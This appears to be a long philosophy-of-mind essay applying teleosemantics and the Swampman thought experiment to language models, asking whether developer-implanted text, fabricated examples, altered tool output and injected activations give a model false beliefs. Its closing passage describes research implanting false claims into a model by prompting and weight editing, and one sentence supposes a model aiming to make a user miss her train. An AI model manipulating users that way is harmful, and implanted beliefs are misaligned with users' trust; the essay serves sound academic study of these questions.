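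A selection history can explain why present features occur together, which is a good answer to Schulte's claim that a history can't explain them. It is harder to accept that this explanation also gives the essence of the kind. Papineau says that nothing can be an aerial insectivore, an animal that catches insects in flight, unless selection has shaped it for that life. A swallow formed by chance that lived entirely on flies it caught in the air would then not be one, which seems wrong. It seems more natural to say that selection explains why there are so many aerial insectivores and why they are so alike, while each animal is one because of how it feeds. A functionalist will likewise say that selection explains why believers are common and alike, but that each is a believer because of how its internal states work.

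### Kim on necessity

In a footnote, Papineau mentions related objections that Kim published in 2021. Kim argues that the 2001 reply fails because a claim about what something is has consequences for imaginary cases too. If being H2O explains what it is to be water, then nothing could be water without being H2O. By the same principle, if a history of selection explains what it is to be a belief, then nothing could be a belief without one, which is what premise 1 says. Teleosemanticists who reject premise 1 can still claim that all actual beliefs have such a history, but not that they have explained what belief is.

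Kim thinks the judgement about Swampman counts against the foundations of teleosemantics. The theory combines success semantics, which explains a belief's truth through the success of the actions it prompts, with the etiological definition of function. Swampman's actions seem to succeed and fail just as Davidson's do, although they have no selection history, so it is doubtful that success semantics needs the etiological definition. Belief may also differ from water in how it is classified. The discovery of water's composition settled what could count as water because chemists already classified substances partly by composition, and there may be no similar basis for belief.

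A teleosemanticist could reply that people already classify beliefs by their purpose. Papineau suggested this in 2001, when he wrote that everyday psychology treats beliefs as designed to track the facts. By 2022 he admitted that he could not assume this when arguing with opponents who deny it.

Papineau's later version meets Kim's demand about necessity because it accepts that Swampman couldn't have beliefs. But it contradicts the everyday judgement about Swampman, which the 2001 reply did not. It also raises Sundt-Ohlsen's question again. Papineau can still say that eating Swamppeople would be wrong because their states play the role of plans and beliefs, but then the wrongness of killing people doesn't depend on their having plans or beliefs in his sense of the words.

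### Weakening the judgement

Kim concludes that teleosemanticists should confront the Swampman objection directly. One way is to make it easier to believe that Swampman's states lack content. Dretske tried this by imagining a whirlwind that assembles an exact duplicate of his Toyota Tercel. The needle on the duplicate's fuel gauge moves with the level of petrol in the tank, but the gauge doesn't have the function of showing that level. He concludes that the gauge doesn't represent the level, and he thinks the same goes for Swampman's beliefs.

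*Teleosemantics and Swampman*, a conference paper, develops this approach with an imaginary machine that makes scale models. Someone puts in a hat, and the machine takes a mould, shrinks it and casts a small plastic hat. This is a model of that particular hat because that hat was its template. If the machine malfunctions and produces a blob that looks like Elvis, the blob isn't a model of Elvis. In the paper's theory, the cerebral cortex, the brain's outer layer, builds models of regularities in much the same way. People generally accept that Swampman has no concept of Davidson's mother, since he has never met her. If every concept needs a template, he has no concept of red or water either.

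The paper also explains why it is natural to talk as if Swampman's states had content. Part of his brain is, by luck, an accurate model of Davidson's house, just as a rock might happen to match the house's shape. Swampman can use the model to find his way around, and observers can assign contents to his states for convenience, saying for example that he opened a door because he expected to see his mother. But if he and Davidson each went to a planet somewhat like Earth, we could tell which of Davidson's judgements there were false, because his models had templates on Earth, while we would have no basis for calling any of Swampman's false.

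If this theory of the cortex is correct, premise 3 looks less secure. But the theory could turn out to be false, and the argument relies heavily on the individual's own past, because the template is something the individual has encountered. Also, if the convenient contents are enough to explain everything Swampman does on Earth, it isn't obvious why explaining Davidson's behaviour requires any other kind of content.

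### Creatures that really existed

Actual cases like Swampman are relevant even if imaginary ones are not, and Peters (2014), in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism*, argues that there have been many. He describes a primitive creature, C1, in whom a random mutation produces a new inner state. Suppose that the state occurs when snakes are near and makes her avoid them. She therefore lives longer and passes the state on to many offspring. In her offspring the state has a short history of selection, so on the teleosemantic view it can represent snakes. In C1 it has no such history and represents nothing, even though she avoids snakes exactly as her offspring do.

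Unlike Swampman, C1 isn't an exact duplicate of anybody, and she has ancestors. Peters says neither difference matters, because the new state has no history in her but has the same causes and effects as in her offspring. A defender might object that evolution proceeds by tiny steps, so no creature acquires representation suddenly. Peters replies that there must still have been a first state that counted as a representation, however little it differed from the state before it. He adds that every type of mental representation must have had a first bearer, so there would have been many creatures like C1.

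This last claim seems too strong, because a new state can have a derived function, as a new bee dance does. So C1's state is a swamp case only if it doesn't come from a mechanism that selection had favoured for producing such states.

Some genuine cases would still remain, since the first mechanisms of this kind had no predecessors. But Papineau's remark about heavy water seems to apply to them. Any glass of water contains an enormous number of heavy-water molecules, which are easy to set aside because they are a tiny fraction of the whole. The first mutants are likewise very few compared with the animals that later inherited their states. Denying content to C1 is also easier to accept than denying it to Swampman, because Swampman can discuss his plans, while few people have firm opinions about whether a primitive creature's first response to snakes was a representation. Peters therefore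 shows that some swamp cases are real, but not that they are common enough to refute the theory.

Peters also reports an objection that Graham Macdonald raised in 1989. If the state of the first mutant, C1, doesn't represent anything, then representing can't be what helped her survive, and it is hard to see how selection could have favoured representation. Teleosemanticists can reply that the first hearts pumped blood before pumping was their function. Similarly, selection favoured C1's state because it kept creatures away from snakes, and later instances represent snakes as a result. But this means that the state was already as helpful to C1 as it was to her descendants, before it had any content.

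The consequence is worse for philosophers who, like Dretske and Michael Tye according to Peters, combine teleosemantics with the view that conscious experience is a kind of representational content. On their combined view, the first creature with the relevant state would have felt nothing, while her offspring would have had experiences but behaved just as she did. Experience would then seem to make no difference to behaviour, though pain surely makes people pull their hands off hot plates. Teleosemanticists can avoid this problem by not explaining consciousness in terms of content.

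### Two laboratories

Richmond (2023), in *What really lives in the swamp?*, keeps the Swampman thought experiment but drops premise 3. He agrees with Millikan that nobody has shown that Swampman has representations. He uses Swampman to test whether scientific explanations that mention representations depend on a history of selection.

His first comparison is with a student who thinks that quantum mechanics requires conscious observers because physicists talk about observation. A teacher could ask the student to imagine a universe with no conscious beings, in which a physics laboratory appears by chance and an experiment begins. The usual explanation of the results would work just as well there, so it doesn't depend on consciousness. The example shows this even though such a universe may be wildly unrealistic.

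Researchers who study how frogs and toads catch prey reason in a similar way. They replace the prey with small dummies, including cardboard cutouts. If the animal's response doesn't change, it doesn't depend on the features the dummy lacks. A cardboard fly doesn't belong to the same real kind as a fly, but that isn't a reasonable objection to the experiment.

Richmond then imagines sending Davidson to one neuroscience laboratory and Swampman to another, with neither laboratory knowing which man it has. Each gives him memory tests, scans his brain and models how he finds his way around. If explanations in terms of representations depended on a history of selection, the laboratory with Swampman should do worse at some point, but Richmond can't find one. He concludes that if the work a kind does in science determines its nature, as teleosemanticists say, they shouldn't define representation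 by selection.

Some teleosemanticists would answer that Swampman acquires a learning history on his first morning. Richmond suggests studying him in the laboratory before he has acquired one. He also asks what millions of years of evolution contributed if a few minutes of learning are enough for the explanations to succeed.

One weakness of the set-up is that both laboratories will assume their man is an ordinary human. If Swampman misjudges distances, the scientists will call this an error, perhaps because they assume that human vision is for judging distance correctly. Swampman doesn't have a human's history, but they still believe he does. In a fairer test, the scientists would know where he came from and would have to decide whether his vision was making mistakes at all. They might point out that he keeps missing his coffee cup. Millikan would ask why reaching the cup, rather than knocking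 it over, counts as success. A functionalist would reply that he keeps trying until he gets a drink and then stops.

Papineau can resist in a different way, because he already concedes that history may add little to an understanding of how representation works today. He says its place is to explain why the same features occur together in so many animals. He had also argued that history is a useful guide to how things work now. If people use an old bicycle as a spinning wheel, knowing that it began as a bicycle helps explain its quirks. But he granted that someone who knew all its present powers would learn nothing more about them from its past. So he can accept the result of Richmond's experiment, provided that the nature of representation depends on comparisons across species. A neuroscientist who wants to know how one rat finds its way home doesn't need to compare species, and on Papineau's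 view she could complete her explanation without mentioning what makes the rat's inner map a representation.

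## Which history counts for a language model: its training or its transcript

A language model's states might get their content from its training, which fixed the weights, or from the much shorter history in its transcript. To apply teleosemantics to implanted text, we need to know whether either history involves selection and, if so, what was selected for.

### Training as selection

In pretraining, a network practises predicting the next token in an enormous collection of text. For each token, the training software calculates a loss:

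loss = −ln P(actual next token | all the tokens before it)

If the network gave the actual token a probability of 0.2, the loss is 1.61. At a probability of 0.5 it would be only 0.69. The software works out how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces it:

new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss

In gradient descent, the gradient lists how steeply the loss rises with each weight, and η is a small number that sets the step size.

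Gradient descent resembles natural selection in that it strengthens internal patterns that help with prediction, so the finished network contains those patterns because they helped. But it changes a single network, which has no rivals or offspring. Neander's 1991 definition of function requires ancestors and genes, so it doesn't cover this case. Dretske's account of learning fits better because it involves a reward strengthening the link between a state and a response. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends Shea's theory for a similar reason, since it drops many of the evolutionary requirements of older teleosemantics.

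The linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro, in *The Darwinian mind of the machine*, argue that training is very fast evolution and that "learning" is the wrong word for it. The choice of word makes little difference to anyone who accepts both evolution and learning as sources of function, but it does affect the comparison with Swampman. If training is evolution, a model at the start of a conversation is like a newborn animal, with an evolutionary past but no personal one.

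Goldstein and Levinstein consider the condition that a state must have the right sort of function to represent anything, and they argue that language models can meet it. Their example is again the Othello model, which came to represent the board because doing so helped it predict moves. Teleosemanticists think animals came to have representations in roughly the same way. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argued earlier, in *Making AI Intelligible* (2021), that historical theories of meaning can cover AI systems once philosophers remove the parts that apply only to human beings.

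The most detailed case comes from Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They ask how the lists of numbers inside a model could be about anything except text, and they set two conditions:

1. The state carries information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes.
2. Evolution, learning or training selected the state because it carried that information.

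They think models easily meet the first condition, because people living in the world wrote the training text and its patterns depend partly on how the world is.

The second condition is harder to meet because pretraining rewards only token prediction, which Coelho Mollo and Millière call the model's proximate function. They argue that a model can also have ultimate functions, such as describing the world accurately, which it performs by predicting tokens. They propose two ways training could produce these ultimate functions.

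Their main argument concerns preference tuning, a later stage of training in which people compare pairs of replies and the developer makes the model more likely to give the preferred kind. Suppose these people consider only accuracy, and prefer a reply that puts Leeds in Yorkshire to one that puts it in Lancashire. Training then strengthens the states that help the model get such things right, because those states carry information about where places are. The finished model can still make mistakes, since a state with the function of tracking the facts may fail to track them.

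Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more tentatively, that pretraining alone can sometimes be enough. There are far more ways to describe a situation than there are situations, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by representing the situation than by memorising sentences. The evidence again comes from Othello. Neel Nanda and colleagues altered a model's activations so that they coded one square as "mine" instead of "yours", and the model's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. Most writing has nothing like a game's fixed board and strict rules, so Coelho Mollo and Millière expect pretraining alone to be enough only in limited domains.

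In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) objects to both routes. A model trained on an artificial language whose words referred to nothing would probably still predict the next symbol well, so good prediction doesn't require any function that involves the world. Fine-tuning, which includes preference tuning, does involve the world, but it is a marginal addition to models that were already impressive without it. Grindrod finds it odd that such an addition should determine whether a model's words mean anything.

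In a 2025 revision of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states have content is a separate question from how impressive the system is. This seems right, since a frog's signals can have content even though frogs do nothing very impressive. Grindrod's artificial language is a better objection to the pretraining route. A historical theorist can answer that the patterns in that language wouldn't come from anything outside it, whereas the patterns in writing about trains come partly from trains. So the same training procedure could produce states about the world when applied to that writing but not when applied to the artificial language.

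The two conditions may also be too easy to meet. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a post by Coelho Mollo and Millière about their paper, points out that engineers also tune the internal states of a simple industrial controller so that it behaves successfully. Teleosemanticists who already find content in bacteria may accept that the controller's states have content too. Coelho Mollo and Millière say in the post that having states with content doesn't require a mind.

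*Are language models rational?* (2024) suggests that the states of a pretrained model might represent things without being beliefs, because truth wasn't the standard they were trained to meet. If fine-tuning then selects some of those states for their contribution to truthful answers, truth becomes part of their standard and they can become beliefs. Their content would still come from pretraining.

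### Words, people or trains

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, accepts the teleosemantic framework but disputes what training selects for. It argues that the states of a pretrained model represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning then redirects those states towards what people believe, as expressed in the training text and in people's judgements of the model's output. On this view, neither stage produces states about trains.

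*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* treats fine-tuning as more training in token prediction, so on its view any implicit beliefs a model has are about correlations between tokens. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) agrees about pretraining but argues that fine-tuning on human feedback is different. Human judges reject an answer because it is false or irrelevant, so its falsity or irrelevance helps cause the model's later dispositions.

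We can test the ICML paper's conclusion by asking what happens when the judges are wrong. A fact about a train leads a judge to a belief, the belief leads to a high rating, and the rating changes the weights. If all the judges wrongly believe that the Leeds train stops at Doncaster, training will favour saying that it does. When the judges' beliefs differ from the facts, training therefore shapes the weights according to the beliefs, which suggests that it selected the model's states for tracking beliefs.

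The trouble with this argument is that it would also apply to children. Parents praise a child for saying "dog" when they believe a dog is there, and they are sometimes mistaken, but nobody concludes that her word "dog" is about her parents' beliefs. Unlike a language model, though, the child also meets dogs, and she can get hurt if she is wrong about one.

*How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026) makes a similar point about animals. Teleosemantics gained credibility by explaining creatures that selection had shaped to feed and flee. Training shapes a model for linguistic adequacy, and the model is connected to the world only through the people who rate its answers. This is a serious objection to the argument from preference tuning, but it depends on a person's judgement standing between the model and the facts. Developers also train models on tasks that software can check, such as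 writing a program that must pass a set of tests. If the program fails, the model gets no reward, whatever anyone believes. So there may be a stronger case that a model's states are about the programs it writes than that they are about trains.

These views give different contents to the state that results when a developer types "The train to Leeds leaves at 9:40":

| What training selected the states for | What this state is about | When it is false |
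|---|---|---|
| Tracking word statistics | Which words tend to follow these | When other words follow more often |
| Tracking human beliefs | What people take to be true about the train | When nobody believes in a 9:40 |
| Tracking the world | The train's departure | When no such train leaves at 9:40 |

If the developer made up the time, the state is false on the last two views but may well be true on the first, because a sentence like this one usually comes before advice about when to leave.

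The ICML paper also argues that a system can deal competently with the world, at least where understanding is concerned, without having states directed at the world. Someone who accepts this argument could agree that the model gives the user sensible advice about catching a 9:40 train and still deny that it has any thoughts about trains. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest in their post that, because training puts models under pressures quite unlike those on people, the contents of models' states may not match any human concept. The state that "9:40" causes might track something useful for prediction that English has no word for.

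### Reading what someone else wrote

Suppose that training does confer functions of some kind. Millikan's idea of a derived function, which explains how a new bee dance can mean something, can then be extended to implanted text. The extension is not one that Millikan makes herself. It has five steps:

1. Pretraining favoured weights that turn whatever text comes first into states that help predict what comes next.
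2. None of that text came from the network itself.
3. A developer types "The train to Leeds leaves at 9:40" into an assistant turn.
4. The weights turn these words into a state, perhaps one that no model has ever been in.
5. The state has the derived function of matching what the words describe.

During pretraining, the network's predictions never become part of the text. If a novel has "9:40" where the network gave a higher probability to "10:15", the software records the loss and the next prediction still starts from "9:40". Somebody else wrote every word the network works from, so implanted text is the normal case in pretraining. The finished model is in a new and unusual situation when it first has to continue text it produced itself.

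On this account, the developer's reasons for typing the sentence don't affect its content, just as a nerve fault doesn't change what a bee's dance means. It also doesn't matter that the sentence appears under the model's name, because pretraining gave the weights the function of processing text of every kind.

It is less clear what the state has to match. Pretraining text includes novels, advertisements and confident mistakes on travel forums. In a thriller where the hero must catch the 9:40, a network predicts the next page better by tracking the plot than by using the real timetable. This suggests that in a purely pretrained model the state means something like "according to this text, a train leaves for Leeds at 9:40", which is true of the transcript whether or not such a train runs.

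Fine-tuning for accuracy could add the function of matching the actual trains. The developer's sentence would then put a pretrained model into a true state and a fine-tuned one into a false state, even if both used it in much the same way.

### What an assistant turn is for

Fine-tuning also changes where some of the text comes from. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own replies and the training software rewards the good ones. On a long task, it may search a file, write down what it found and use the note twenty steps later. The states that assistant turns cause might therefore acquire another function, recording what the model itself has claimed and done.

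If they have this function, implanted text can also be wrong about what the model did earlier. The words "I checked the timetable. The train to Leeds leaves at 9:40" would produce a state partly about a train and partly about the model's earlier work. The part about the model would be false even if a train did leave at 9:40.

But selection on self-generated replies may not have produced this function. In those replies, what the model wrote and what appeared in the assistant turn were always the same, just as nearly all the small dark things around Fodor's frog were insects. To tell which one training favoured, we have to ask which one explains the rewards, because counting cases can't separate them, and the answer seems to vary.

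An assistant is rewarded partly for consistency, because users dislike being told that a departure time is 9:40 in one message and 10:15 in the next. But a user sees only the words in the transcript, so a reply consistent with them will please her no matter who wrote them. If only this consistency were rewarded, the function of the state would be to track what the assistant appears to have said. Implanted text would not make such a state false, because the assistant does appear to have said it.

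Suppose a model relies on its own earlier work, adding up some journey times at step three and using the total at step nine. In training, this strategy earned rewards because the model had done the sum, usually correctly. A total typed in at random would have led to failure. On Millikan's theory, a state's content includes the conditions that explain its past successes, if those conditions vary with the state. One of those conditions is that the model did the earlier work, so the state could mean that the model has done the work. In that case, the state would be false if the total had been implanted.

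The training history is also mixed. In instruction tuning, a model trains on sample requests paired with good replies, often written by people, so it encounters assistant turns whose words came from someone else. Training it on altered transcripts as well, and rewarding it for noticing the alterations, would strengthen the case that its states have the function of recording authorship.

So under teleosemantics, whether an implanted "I checked" is an error depends on the details of fine-tuning. If training gave the model only the job of reading text, or gave assistant turns only the job of displaying what the assistant appears to have said, nothing has gone wrong. But if training gave those turns the job of recording work the model has done, the model has a false record of its own past. That would be closer to Davidson's verdict about memory, but for a different reason, because the record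 would have content and be wrong.

### Examples inside a transcript

A model can also learn from its transcript. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who gave GPT-3 a few colour names with the numbers computers use to display them. The model could then supply suitable numbers for other colours. Its weights didn't change, so whatever it learned lasted only as long as the text was in its input. Researchers call this in-context learning.

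Coelho Mollo and Millière think a transcript can give a model's states new functions. They cite Johannes von Oswald and colleagues, who found that transformers trained on certain prediction tasks had developed a form of gradient descent inside their ordinary processing. If large models do something similar, the examples in a transcript may select among possible patterns of activation, much as training selects among weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière wrote in 2023 that this qualifies as genuine learning, but their 2025 revision presents this account as one prominent theory among several.

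*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) studies a simpler case. A model receives lists of fruits generated by random walks around a hidden map on which each fruit has a fixed place. A linear probe, a simple program that reads the model's activations, can recover the layout of the map. As the title indicates, worked examples get the model to use what it has represented. This step is essential for Shea because, in his view, a map inside a system has content only if it helps explain how the system performs its task.

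Reading worked examples isn't learning in Dretske's sense. A model that reads three solved problems hasn't tried anything or been rewarded, unlike the animal that reached right and found a peanut. A transcript comes closer if the model gives an answer, the user says it is wrong, and the model tries again. The model's next answer then depends partly on how its last one turned out. That may be enough for Shea, who allows several processes to sustain a system's behaviour. It probably isn't enough for Dretske, because the correction acts as more text and doesn't strengthen any lasting link.

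On Millikan's theory, the examples in the transcript can matter without counting as a learning history. Pretraining gave the model a mechanism whose job is to fit whatever pattern the earlier text contains, just as evolution gave the baby Zeb a mechanism for recognising whoever looks after him. Because the mechanism's job is defined in terms of the earlier text, the transcript matters in the same way as Zeb's dealings with Abe.

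The difference between these accounts shows when somebody makes up the examples. Imagine a developer who writes three earlier exchanges in which the assistant turns a ticket code into a departure time:

- L14 means 9:14.
- L22 means 9:22.
- L31 means 9:31.

The user thanks the assistant for each correct answer. But no railway uses such codes, and neither the questions nor the thanks are real. A real user now asks about L40, and the model answers 9:40.

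If content has to come from past success, these exchanges give the model's state none, because no answer in them ever helped anyone catch a train. The model is like an animal whose brain a surgeon has wired so that it reaches right when a light comes on. The animal has this link, but not because the light ever indicated a peanut.

The model's state has a derived function even when the exchanges are fabricated. The events they describe never happened, but the text is in the transcript, and the model's mechanism has done its job of finding the pattern in it. The resulting state represents the pattern correctly but misrepresents the trains, since no train has the code L40. Similarly, a person who learns a rule from a hoax textbook acquires a belief with definite content, which is false because the textbook's subject matter was invented.

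### Injected states

Implanted text goes through all of the model's usual processing. Activation injection bypasses part of that processing, so for injected activations it matters whether a theory bases a state's content on the system that produces the state or on the system that uses it.

An imaginary model makes the difference easier to see. Suppose its middle layers code departure times with a single number, a, and the later layers use the rule:

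minutes after nine = 10 × a

When the model reads "9:14", the earlier layers set a to 1.4. A researcher adds 2.6, which raises a to 4.0, and the model tells the user to leave in time for a 9:40 train. The producer here is the layers that turn text into a value of a, and the consumer is the layers that turn that value into advice.

Papineau and Millikan determine what a state means by how its consumer uses it. On their view, the state means that there is a train at 9:40, because the later layers respond to 4.0 with advice that succeeds only if there is one. How the number came to be 4.0 is irrelevant. The state is false if the only train leaves at 9:14. Their view also implies that after Nanda's change to the Othello square, the model's state misrepresents the game.

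On Neander's theory, content depends on what the producer has the function of responding to. The researcher set a to 4.0, so the earlier layers didn't produce that value in response to anything. Neander can still give the state a content in this example, because those layers have the function of producing 4.0 when they process "9:40", and the injected state is of the same type despite its abnormal cause. Similarly, an electrode that set off a frog's usual prey signal would presumably produce a state of the usual type.

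The two approaches can give different answers when the injected vector puts the model into a state that no text could produce. The earlier layers do not have the function of producing such a state, so it has no content on a producer-based theory. A consumer-based theory can still give it content if the later layers' rule covers it, as the bees' rule covers a dance longer than any real bee has performed. But the rule must have a basis in selection. If the later layers respond in a way that played no part in their training, Millikan and Papineau have no past success to appeal to in giving the state content.

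A similar split might affect implanted text if we treat assistant turns as messages from a model to its later self. The producer would then be the process that writes the words, and the implanted sentence would be like a recorded eagle call that a zoologist plays through a loudspeaker. For a consumer-based theorist, the recording still means that there is an eagle, which is false. A producer-based theorist has to decide whether a copy of a call counts as a call. It seems simpler to treat the layers that process the text as the producer, because they work normally no matter who typed it.

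### Actual swamp cases

Papineau's 2001 defence of teleosemantics compared belief to water and relied on swamp creatures being rare. But developers can insert words into a model's turns as often as they like. If each insertion produced a swamp state, there would soon be too many exceptions to dismiss.

Implanted text does not produce swamp states, provided that training confers functions. A model that reads an implanted sentence uses weights that training shaped for reading text. That mechanism has a normal history even if the developer's input is unusual, and by the standard of pretraining the input is ordinary too. So implanted text gives critics of Papineau no new examples, however common it becomes.

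Injected states that no text could produce are better candidates, because such a state might guide a model's answers for a while without having any selected function. But only a researcher with access to a model's activations can create one, and to fill the role of a belief it would have to do much more than make the model more likely to produce a particular word. Papineau could treat these cases as chemists might treat heavy water.

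Training runs also contain something like the first mutants in Peters's argument. A network starts with random weights, and some of its patterns happen to help with prediction before any adjustment has favoured them. These patterns are swamp cases of a kind, but they are very crude, and training begins to adjust them immediately.

If the ICML paper were right, there would be many more cases. Suppose that training selected a model's states only for tracking word statistics and human opinions, but that these states still did everything that beliefs about trains do. Then every ordinary conversation about a timetable, even one without implanted text, would contain states that filled the role of a belief about trains without having been selected to track trains.

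Papineau would have to say that the states don't really fill the role, that training did select them for tracking the world, or that models, like Swampman, don't represent trains. His later theory allows the third answer because it ties representation to selection even in imaginary cases. But that answer is harder to accept about systems that millions of people consult than about an imaginary man. Papineau therefore has his own reason to want arguments like Coelho Mollo and Millière's to succeed.

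### The etiological verdicts

These verdicts assume that fine-tuning for accuracy has given the model's states the function of tracking the world, and that the states do enough to count as beliefs. If training selected the states only for tracking word statistics, none of them is about trains in any of the cases.

In case 1, the model believes that a train leaves for Leeds at 9:40. The content of this belief comes from the trained mechanism that reads the text, so it doesn't matter that the model would probably have written the same words itself. The model also has a false record of checking the timetable, but only if fine-tuning gave assistant turns the function of recording the model's own work. That record would be false even if the model was very likely to have claimed that it checked.

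The content is the same in case 2, where the model would almost never have written the words. Pretraining text often changes subject abruptly, so a remark about trains in a French lesson is the kind of input the mechanism deals with. If the model has just explained that it can't look up timetables, its record of its own commitments now contains a contradiction. Fine-tuning may have given it ways of resolving contradictions, and these could prevent it from believing the sentence.

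In case 3 the model wrote the sentence itself and called the tool, so any record of its own work is true. But the altered figure leads it to believe there is a 9:40 train, which is false if the only train is the 9:14. On a consumer-based theory, the state is about whatever would make the resulting advice succeed, which could be a different train that left at 9:40. But training with tools may have given the model the function of tracking the particular entry that a tool has looked up. The belief would then be about the 9:14, as it is on the personal-history view. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether content in such a system belongs to the model or to the whole arrangement of model, tools and memory. If it belongs to the whole arrangement, somebody has tampered with one of the arrangement's internal signals, and the case begins to resemble activation injection.

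In case 4, if the later layers use the injected state as they use states that come from text, the state means that there is a 9:40 train. Consumer-based theorists can say this even when no text would have produced the state. Producer-based theorists can say it only if the earlier layers have the function of producing states of that type. Neither group can attribute content to a vector that makes the model behave in ways unrelated to its training.

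The verdict is clearest in Case 5, the model built by chance. In their revised paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière call such a model "Swamp LLM" and deny that its states are about anything. Those states did not arise through selection, so there is no principled way to say which of the model's outputs are successes and which are failures. An implanted sentence doesn't give its states content, because the weights that process the sentence have no function to pass on to the resulting state. Examples in the transcript, whether made-up or genuine, would do so only if in-context learning can create functions independently of training.

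Coelho Mollo and Millière add that even brief fine-tuning would begin to give content to the chance-built model's states. The weights might hardly change, since they already match those of a trained model. A historical theorist can still count this as selection, because the training would have corrected any weights that did worse. Natural selection can similarly keep a useful trait the same for millions of years.

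A network could go through pretraining only and, by luck, end up with exactly the weights of a fine-tuned model. According to historical theories, its states would have whatever content pretraining can provide but lack the content that fine-tuning gave its double. If the developer typed "I checked the timetable. The train to Leeds leaves at 9:40" into both, they would give the user the same advice. But the fine-tuned model may have a false belief about the train and a false record of having checked the timetable, while the lucky one may represent only what is written.

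## Whether implanted text does the work of a belief

The functionalist and historical verdicts on the train to Leeds all depend on the assumption that the state caused by "9:40" does enough to count as a belief. To test this, researchers need a standard that separates belief from mere repetition.

### Four standards for belief

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) propose four requirements for counting a representation inside a language model as a belief. They look inside the model because the usual ways of finding out what someone believes don't work on it. An experimenter can pay people for accurate forecasts, which gives them a reason to report what they really think, but a model can't receive the money. Researchers can, however, read and change every number inside a network.

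An internal marker of truth is a pattern in a model's activations that separates the statements the model takes to be true from those it takes to be false. The requirements for such a marker are accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use, and it can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy means that the marker is right about most questions the model should be able to answer. This requirement applies to the marker in general, so a marker can meet it and still be wrong about a particular sentence. Suppose a marker classes "Paris is the capital of France" as true and "Penguins can fly" as false. If it also classes "The train to Leeds leaves at 9:40" as true once the developer has typed the sentence, and no such train runs, the model has recorded a falsehood in the same way as it records facts.

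Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its evidence. They point out that whoever controls a model's training data and prompts can, like Descartes's demon, trick it into terrible beliefs, which is roughly what the developer does here. They preferred to require accuracy because it is easier to test and because true beliefs help explain why models perform well.

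Coherence means that the marker treats related statements consistently. If it classes the 9:40 departure as true, it should also class "The Leeds train leaves at twenty to ten" as true and "The Leeds train doesn't leave at 9:40" as false. It should be consistent on combinations too, such as "The train leaves at 9:40 and Leeds is in Yorkshire". In earlier work, the two philosophers tested probes that seemed to detect truth in common facts with more than 80 per cent accuracy. When they added sentences containing "not", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60 per cent, because the probes were detecting something that only correlated with truth in the original sentences.

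Uniformity means that the same marker works across subjects. Without it, a probe trained on geography couldn't show whether a model believes something about trains. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the pattern for truth can differ even between positive and negative statements about cities, which is some evidence that models lack a single marker. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement, since it makes beliefs easier for people to find. A functionalist has little reason to insist on it, because a model could store beliefs about trains and cities differently as long as both functioned as beliefs.

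Functionalists care most about the use requirement, which is that the marker must affect what the model writes. In one imagined test, a person going out in the rain can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. A researcher pushes the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model then recommends the newspaper, it was using that state. In the train example, the researcher would do the same to the 9:40 state and see whether the model stops telling the user to leave at 9:25.

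Tests of whether a model uses implanted text as a belief are hard to design because the same belief can lead to many different outputs. A model with the goal of making the user miss her train would rely on the same belief about the departure time as a helpful model, but would give her different advice.

### A map that the model hardly uses

A probe that finds 9:40 in a model's activations doesn't show that the model uses it. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how a powerful probe could mislead researchers about the Othello model. The probe might recover the list of moves from the activations and compute the board from them, even if the model never did.

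A model can also build a structure and then make little use of it. In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, the study of fruits on hidden maps, the model reads a walk of 48 to 80 steps and must name the fruit two places to the right of another. Because "right" depends on the map's orientation, the prompt uses a few pairs of fruits to show the direction. Lepori and colleagues had found that models failed at this task even after forming the map.

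The new study puts complete worked examples before the question. Each example has its own walk, with the fruits in different places, and its own solved pairs. Three Qwen models did better at the task with up to 32 of these examples. But a probe recovered the map from the final walk about equally well with 32 examples or none, so the examples hadn't given the models a better map.

To test whether the model had begun to use the map more, the researchers erased it. Let h be the list of numbers for one fruit and h̄ the average list for all the fruits. P keeps only the part of a list that lies in the few directions that carry the map. They replaced h with

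h − P(h − h̄)

This moves every fruit to the same point on the map and leaves the rest of h unchanged. They repeated the step with newly trained probes because traces of the map could remain in other directions. As a comparison, they did the same in random directions.

Erasing the map hurt the model's answers more than the random erasure did, and the gap was larger when the prompt contained worked examples. The examples therefore seem to have made the model rely more on the map, though still only partly. Some of the improvement probably came from shortcuts, such as ruling out fruits that couldn't be the answer.

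Suppose implanted text gives a time of 9:40, and the model then advises the user when to leave. The model might represent the time in a state that a probe can read but base its advice on a different state. A researcher could test this by changing the first state to represent 10:15 while leaving "9:40" in the transcript. If the model now tells the user to leave at 10:00, its advice depends on that state. If the advice stays the same, that state is not the belief, but another one might be.

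The fruit experiment also suggests that the surrounding text can determine whether the model uses a state. The sentence about the train might produce a readable state that the model doesn't use if it appears in the middle of a French lesson, but one that the model does use if it follows a question about trains.

### How deeply a false claim can go

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, measured how closely a false claim implanted in a model behaves like something the model learned in the ordinary way. Most of their experiments used Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, and 24 false claims of varying plausibility. The most plausible concerned events after the model's training data ended. Those in between were conceivable but false news stories and technical claims, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. The least plausible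 included the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

The researchers gave each claim a background story several paragraphs long and implanted it in three ways:

- **Prompting.** Another model wrote 20 persuasive system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- **Editing weights.** A technique called AlphaEdit changed the weights that link a subject to a particular fact.
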